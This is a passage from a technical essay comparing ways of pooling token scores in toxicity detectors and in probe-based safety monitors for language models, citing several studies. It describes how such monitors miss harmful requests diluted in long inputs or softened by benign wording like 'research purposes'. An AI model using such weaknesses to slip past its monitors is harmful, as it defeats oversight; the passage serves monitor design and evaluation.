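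ToxiGen's benign statements help show whether a detector catches stereotypes by treating the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. A test with only toxic posts would reward that shortcut. *SarcasTraps* suggests that false alarms are a real risk, since GPT-4.1 flagged 26% of the harmless entries without sarcasm and Llama-3.3-70B flagged 42%. Some of those flags may be reactions to the hostile titles above the entries, which the models also read. ToxiGen's statements have no titles, and the benign ones name the same groups as the toxic ones. If a max-pooling detector has learned to assign a stereotype's toxicity to the group's name, it should flag many of the benign statements too and highlight the name in each.

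## Alternatives to the maximum

A detector can keep its token scores and change only the pooling function. Most research on this choice is about sound recordings and language model monitoring, so the evidence for toxic posts is largely indirect.

Any average of the token scores, weighted or not, lies between the lowest and highest scores, so at the same threshold it never flags a post that the maximum doesn't flag. Averaging can remove some of the maximum's false positives, but it can't catch a sarcastic post in which every token scores low. Catching such a post requires different token scores or a separate score for the whole post.

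### Six other rules

| Rule | Post score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + ... + s_n) / n |
| Linear softmax | (s_1² + ... + s_n²) / (s_1 + ... + s_n) |
| Attention | (w_1 s_1 + ... + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + ... + w_n) |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)...(1 − s_n) |
| Top-k mean | mean of the k highest token scores |
| Maximum of a rolling mean | highest mean over any k adjacent tokens |

Linear softmax is a weighted average in which each token's weight is its own score, so a token at 0.9 gets 18 times the weight of one at 0.05. In attention pooling, the model learns to compute each token's weight from that token's vector, so a token with a high score can have hardly any influence on the post's score.

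Four invented posts show how the rules differ. Post A has one token at 0.9 and 19 at 0.05. Post B has the same insult in a longer text, with one token at 0.9 and 199 at 0.05. Post C has 17 tokens at 0.05 and three adjacent tokens at 0.6, which might be a phrase in which no single word is a strong insult. Post D is harmless, with 200 tokens at 0.05. The attention example assumes a weight of 100 for every token above 0.5 and a weight of 1 for every other token. For the last two rules, k is 3.

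| Rule | A | B | C | D (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear softmax | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Attention | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-or | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Top-three mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Rolling mean of three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum classifies all four correctly. But this assumes that the token scores are right, since no rule can tell a real insult from an error if both produce the same list of scores. If the 0.9 in post A is a mistake, like the high score for the "nt" in "magnificient", then the rules that score A low are correct.

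The mean, linear softmax and attention all score B lower than A, although the insult is the same. This is dilution, in which a short toxic passage affects the score less as harmless text is added. Lowering the threshold helps the mean only a little. Before rounding, the mean is 0.054 for B and 0.050 for the harmless D, and ordinary variation in the scores of 199 harmless tokens could easily hide that difference. With linear softmax, a threshold of 0.1 would separate B from D but would still miss the insult in a long enough post.

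The top-three mean doesn't dilute as a post gets longer, because it ignores all but the three highest-scoring tokens. This depends on k being fixed. Averaging the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens instead would use two tokens in A and 20 in B, giving scores of 0.48 and 0.09.

The last two rules agree in the table only because the high scores in C are adjacent. If the three tokens at 0.6 were far apart, the top-three mean would still be 0.60, but the rolling mean would fall to 0.23. The rolling mean suits an insult spread over a phrase, such as "lacks the mental capacity". The top-three mean also responds to three mild insults in different sentences, or to three unrelated errors.

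### Why noisy-or flags harmless posts

Noisy-or is the only one of the six that can exceed the maximum. It gives the probability that at least one token is toxic, assuming independence. For post D that is

1 − 0.95^200 = 0.99996

so the rule is nearly certain that a harmless post is toxic. At 0.05 per token, a post crosses a threshold of 0.5 once it has 14 tokens. For a 200-token post to stay below 0.5, its tokens would have to average about 0.003. Few detectors have token scores that accurate near zero.

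Noisy-or makes more sense for a handful of sentences. In the earlier reply that begins "Cute theory", readers might rate the three slights 0.4 each and 0.7 together. Noisy-or gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, which is close to the readers' combined rating, while any average gives 0.4. However, the formula doesn't account for how one slight changes the meaning of the next. It would also score a harmless post of 50 sentences at 0.92 if each sentence scored 0.05.

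### What the model learns under each rule

The pooling function also affects training. When only the post has a label, each token's training signal is proportional to how much the post score would change if that token's score changed slightly. Under the maximum, this gradient is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for all the others. In the post about the mayor, only "idiot" gets a signal, although the update can still change the other scores because all tokens share the same BERT model.

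The maximum passes gradient only to the highest-scoring token, while the mean passes the same gradient, 1/n, to every token's score. A toxic label therefore pushes up the score of "the" as much as the score of "idiot". This is fine for harmless posts, where every token should score low.

For linear softmax the gradient is

(2 s_i − post score) / (s_1 + ... + s_n)

which is positive for tokens that score more than half the post score and negative for the rest. The post about the mayor has a linear softmax score of 0.68, so the dividing line is 0.34. Its toxic label raises "idiot" (0.96), "spineless" (0.62) and "stinks" (0.55) and lowers the other seven words. This is close to what we'd want, although annotators hadn't marked "stinks". The rule reinforces whatever the model already half believes, so a toxic word that starts out with a low score gets pushed lower.

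Attention can reduce a harmless post's score either by lowering the suspicious token's score or by leaving that score unchanged and shifting weight to other tokens. If it shifts the weight in "Nobody should call the referee an idiot", the detector correctly clears the post but still gives "idiot" a high token score. A moderator looking at token scores in other posts might then see highlights that had little to do with the result.

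Wang, Li and Metze (2018) derived these gradients in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* and tested five pooling rules on sound recordings. Their networks had to recognise 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds in ten-second YouTube clips. The training labels listed only which sounds each clip contained, but the test also measured whether a network could find the seconds in which each sound occurred. The figures are percentages.

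| Rule | Precision (finding the seconds) | Recall (finding the seconds) | F1 (finding the seconds) | F1 (whole clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 45.3 |
| Mean | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Linear softmax | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Exponential softmax | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 48.5 |
| Attention | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 49.2 |

The maximum had the highest precision and by far the lowest recall, as expected from its gradients. The model trained with it learned to recognise the most obvious second of a siren and missed much of the rest. Exponential softmax weights each score by its exponential, so for scores between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest. This rule therefore behaved much like the mean.

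The gap narrowed in a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on 2 million clips and tested it on the same task. The maximum's F1 for identifying the seconds in which a sound occurs rose to 42.2, against 45.4 for linear softmax, and the two were almost level on whole clips. The maximum's low recall may also matter less for toxicity, because most toxic spans in the SemEval data are single words and finding that one word is enough, whereas a siren can last for most of a clip. Low recall is still a problem in posts with several insults, such as the one in which Xiang and colleagues' model highlighted "liar" but not "coward" or "clown". Their model was also trained on span labels, so a better pooling rule should help most where nobody has marked spans.

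Noisy-or in principle sends a signal to every token, but the signal is often very weak. In their other 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues trained speech recognisers using only a list of the speech sounds in each recording. The error rate was 40.7% with the maximum and 91.5% with noisy-or. In one recording of 130 time steps, the noisy-or network gave a sound that was present a probability of about 0.02 at every step. These probabilities combined to a score of 0.93 for the recording, which left almost no error to correct even though the network hadn't found the sound at any step.

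Mistakes had the reverse effect. When a network wrongly detected a sound at seven steps in a row, the maximum penalised the error once, but noisy-or would have penalised all seven steps. Networks trained with noisy-or therefore tended to give every step a low score. A toxicity detector trained with noisy-or could classify posts reasonably well without producing usable highlights.

### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

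Since 2025, much of the new evidence on pooling has come from monitors for language models. Many of these monitors are probes, small classifiers that read vectors the language model has already computed and so need very little extra computation. They detect dangerous requests or replies rather than toxicity, so their error rates don't carry over to comment sections, but their designers also have to choose how to combine token scores.

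In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared six rules for recognising conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The rules were the mean, the maximum, the score of the last token, attention, a softmax weighted by the token scores, and the maximum of a rolling mean over 40 tokens. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best and performed similarly.

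McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its words, and the three best rules use all of them. The two maximum rules performed nearly as well as the others only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to determine the label. This fits the idea that the maximum works when the label depends on a short phrase. Toxicity labels often do, judging by the high scores of simple word lists on the SemEval data. The mean's success on high-stakes conversations is therefore weak evidence for using it on toxic posts.

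Their examples show that attention can keep one high-scoring word from deciding the result, but can also let harmless text hide a problem. In a message about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe put more weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. In another example, a harmful request got a lower score than it should have because it followed an ordinary question about a trip to Barcelona.

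*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the maximum with the mean on another task, detecting false statements in language models' answers. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations of model and question-answering dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 points on average on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 100. On longer answers, it did clearly better in one case and tied in the other. Like Kim's 2014 network, these detectors pool features instead of scores, so the result may not carry over to a detector that pools toxicity scores.

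### Waiting for more than one high score

Some monitors flag a text only after several suspicious tokens. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built one that reads a language model's reply as the model writes it and stops the reply after k harmful tokens. This is equivalent to pooling by the k-th highest score, because a text has at least k tokens above the threshold exactly when its k-th highest score is above it. With k = 3, posts A and B would score 0.05 and post C 0.60.

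As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. That trade-off suits their data because their harmful replies are long, averaging about 416 words, and a third of those words count as harmful, partly because they labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence. Such a reply has well over 100 harmful words, so requiring ten rarely means missing it. In a comment section, however, a toxic comment whose only insult is "idiot" could be missed even at k = 2.

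Requiring more than one high-scoring token before flagging a post should help most on long posts. In the earlier example, where errors are independent and affect one harmless token in 1,000, the maximum flags 63.2% of harmless posts with 1,000 tokens. Requiring two high-scoring tokens reduces this to 26.4%, and requiring three reduces it to 8.0%. But if errors come in runs of 20, a single misreading produces enough high-scoring tokens to flag the post, so requiring three hardly helps.

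*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor with a stricter rule, which requires two consecutive tokens to be classified as unsafe or controversial. A lone error on "nt" wouldn't trigger it. A lone "idiot" wouldn't either if the score dropped right after the insult, as it should in a detector trained on toxic spans. Qwen3Guard's scores can stay high for longer because each one is based on the reply so far, not just the latest word. The monitor was slightly less accurate than a version that reads the complete reply.

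Requiring two or more tokens may not stop a monitor from reacting to keywords. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested Li and colleagues' monitor and Qwen3Guard's on 300 replies in which annotators had marked the first unsafe token. Both tended to stop a reply before that point, which the paper attributes to overreacting to keywords. That is plausible, but Li and colleagues deliberately trained their monitor to anticipate harm, and stopping early in a reply that does become harmful isn't a false positive. Testing both monitors on harmless replies with alarming vocabulary would settle whether they overreact to keywords.

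Li and colleagues also use the maximum during training. Their network has a second scorer for the complete reply, and they add a penalty when that scorer classifies a reply as harmful but no token scores high. Removing the penalty lowered average F1 by 0.9 to 5.4 points, depending on model size. They justify the penalty by assuming that harmful tokens occur only in harmful replies, which is the lower-bound premise. But its formula enforces the upper-bound premise, that a harmful reply must contain a harmful token. The penalty has no effect when the second scorer classifies the reply as harmless, however high the token scores are.

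Other recent monitors keep the maximum. *PGuard* (2026), a November report from Alibaba, describes a monitor that flags any position where the probability of some category of harm crosses its threshold. Two versions of the monitor carry information forward from earlier tokens, so each score combines evidence from several positions. These versions detected harmful replies better than one that scored each position from the language model's vectors alone. Contextual toxicity scores similarly combine evidence from several tokens.

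### Dilution and isolated spikes

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach conflicting conclusions about the maximum. One reports that it worked far better than weighted averaging on long inputs, and the other attributes false alarms to it.

In the first study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. The overall error in the last column also includes short texts and counts a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a miss.

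| Rule | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of a rolling mean | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

The mean and attention missed nearly every harmful request surrounded by code, an extreme case of dilution. (Kramár and colleagues describe attention's problem on long inputs as "overtriggering", but their figures show misses and no false alarms.) The maximum missed almost nothing, but it flagged 7.76% of the long harmless inputs, compared with 0.3% of ordinary short ones, so its overall error was worse than attention's. The rolling mean, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses attention weights within each window, avoided most of the misses and most of the false alarms.

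Their maximum differs slightly from the one in a toxicity detector because it adds up the highest values from several separate scorers. The choice of training data also matters. An attention probe that was also trained on long inputs missed only 1.34% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.17% of the harmless ones, but training cost 22 times as much. Changing the pooling rule after training is risky. When a probe was trained with attention and then scored by its maximum token value, it missed no long harmful inputs but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

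In the second paper, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, where a student's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a harmful one. They argue that both the maximum and softmax weighting let a few such terms decide the result. They instead average the token scores over windows of 16 tokens and take the mean of the eight highest averages. They also penalise uneven scores in harmless training texts.

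With both changes, the probes caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, at a false positive rate of 1%. Changing the pooling rule alone produced a smaller gain. On the chemistry tests, replacing softmax weighting with the mean of eight windows raised a ranking measure that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9 to 81.0 on one language model, from 73.5 to 75.5 on a second and from 76.4 to 77.6 on a third. Results on the first model varied by nearly three points between runs.

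Because the windows overlap, a single high-scoring token appears in 16 of them and can fill all eight places by itself. The rule is therefore weaker than He and colleagues suggest when they describe it as requiring several windows to support a flag. Averaging within each window limits the token's effect, but the older method also did this. The improvement may come mainly from training, where the new rule spreads the signal over several windows instead of concentrating it on one.

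The two papers are compatible because they address different errors. Kramár et al. had to find a short harmful passage in an enormous text, so they needed a rule that ignores the harmless part. He et al. worked with exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens and had to avoid reacting to isolated spikes, which are single high scores unsupported by the scores around them. Softmax weighting can fail in both situations. Suppose one token has 10,000 times the weight of each of the others. It has 77% of the total weight in a text of 3,000 tokens and nearly determines the result, but in a text of 900,000 tokens it has only 1.1% and little effect.

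Averaging token scores over short windows and then taking the highest average, or the highest few, addresses both errors. For toxicity, the window has to be short. If a single insult scores 0.9 and the tokens around it score 0.05, a 3-token window averages 0.33 and a 16-token window averages 0.10. A detector with 16-token windows would need either a very low threshold or token scores that stay high for several words around an insult. The probes' scores can be far above 1, so one strong enough token can dominate even a long window, but a toxicity score between 0 and 1 cannot.

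### Windows with their own scores

A detector can also score each window as a unit instead of averaging token scores. The peer review study mentioned earlier, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, does this with 510-token windows. Each window overlaps the next by 254 tokens, so any passage up to that length fits inside at least one window. Without the overlap, a boundary could cut an insulting sentence in two.

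*A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora* (2020) describes a more elaborate version for extremist documents. The detector scores each segment of a document separately for abuse and for intent to act. For each group of three adjacent segments, it multiplies the highest abuse score by the highest intent score, and the document gets the highest product. Suppose one segment scores 0.8 for abuse and 0.1 for intent, and the next scores 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores within each segment would give only 0.08 and 0.09, but multiplying the highest scores across both gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

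Unlike a maximum over segments, this rule can recognise a combination that neither segment contains by itself. It works because the researchers knew which two elements to look for. An insult such as "I like him and he's white" has no such list of elements, so a detector would have to process the whole sentence to find it.

### Letting a language model judge the whole post

A language model can classify a whole post directly, with no token scores to combine. It can take a later apology into account, recognise a stereotype that no single word expresses, and follow instructions about quoted slurs. But its verdict, unlike a maximum, is not linked to a particular word. The model can write an explanation or quote the offending phrase, but these may not reflect what determined the verdict.

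A language model can also overlook a short passage in a long text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones and made more mistakes about which sentences were harmful. Harmful sentences near the beginning were generally the easiest to find.

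The test is harder than moderation in one way, because a moderation model that finds only three of ten toxic sentences would still flag the post. The test also doesn't cover a single insult in a long text, the hardest case for a whole-post verdict, because the dilution tests had at least ten harmful sentences. The random sentences also don't form a coherent post.

Kramár and colleagues' results come closer to that case. They had three of Google's 2025 models give each very long input a single label. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the harmful inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. Newer models probably do better, and an ordinary comment is thousands of times shorter. For posts of a few hundred words, dilution is unlikely to seriously affect a strong model, but a small, cheap one should be tested for it.

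Classifying sentences one at a time avoids dilution but, like taking the maximum, lets one false alarm flag a whole post. On Wikipedia comments, Ghorbanpour and Fraser's most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, flagged 94% of the toxic sentences when given each one alone. It also flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, a rate we can calculate from its precision and the share of toxic sentences. If a platform flagged a post whenever the model flagged any of its sentences, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 74% of harmless ten-sentence posts. When the models were given many sentences together, the share they flagged was much closer to the share that was actually toxic.

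Implicit toxicity remained harder to detect in every setting. On a collection of offensive tweets, the same model detected 87% of the explicitly offensive ones but 59% of the implicit ones. Classifying the whole post makes it possible to catch implicitly toxic posts, but the model still has to capture their meaning.

### Taking the larger of two scores

A hybrid detector can use both methods and give the post

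post score = max(highest token score, whole-post score)

This removes the assumption that a post is no more toxic than its most toxic word, because a post can now score higher than any of its tokens. It keeps the assumption that a post is at least that toxic, since one high token score still gives the post a high score.

The table shows three invented cases. In the third, the whole-post model has overlooked an insult in a long text.

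| | Quoted insult | Stereotype with no toxic phrase | Insult in a long post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Whole-post score | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Larger of the two | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the two | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Correct decision | clear | flag | flag |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hybrid catches the stereotype but wrongly flags the quotation. If the thresholds for the maximum and the whole-post model stay the same, the hybrid flags every harmless post that either one flags. If each flags 5% of harmless posts, the hybrid flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how many of those posts both flag.

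The whole-post score alone would classify the first two cases correctly, so the token scores improve the hybrid's decisions only where the whole-post model misses an insult. Such misses are most likely in long posts, where the maximum also produces the most false alarms. A platform could set a much higher threshold for token scores than for the whole-post score, so that a single word overrides the whole-post score only if it is a severe insult.

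Taking the mean instead avoids flagging the quotation but misses the stereotype. McKenzie and colleagues tried combining a probe's score with a language model's by taking the larger score, the mean, or the language model's score alone, and the mean worked most consistently. But they combined scores only for conversations on which the probe was unsure, and both methods were meant to detect the same thing. With toxicity, the two scores can disagree for a good reason, as they do for a stereotype, and averaging then weakens the correct score.

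Another arrangement sends only some posts to the slower model. *PGuard* describes a system that passes flagged text to a second model. For toxicity, this could remove many false positives on quotations, but the second model would never receive a stereotype with low token scores. Kramár and colleagues instead send the uncertain cases, those with middling probe scores. The combination had a lower error than either method alone when Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 8% of inputs, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. Sending uncertain cases wouldn't help with a stereotype that scores 0.10 either, because that score is too low to count as uncertain. To catch such posts, the whole-post model has to read posts with low token scores, or at least a random sample of them.

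A hybrid detector should also highlight a word only when that word's score caused the flag. If the whole-post score caused it, the highest-scoring word may have nothing to do with the decision.
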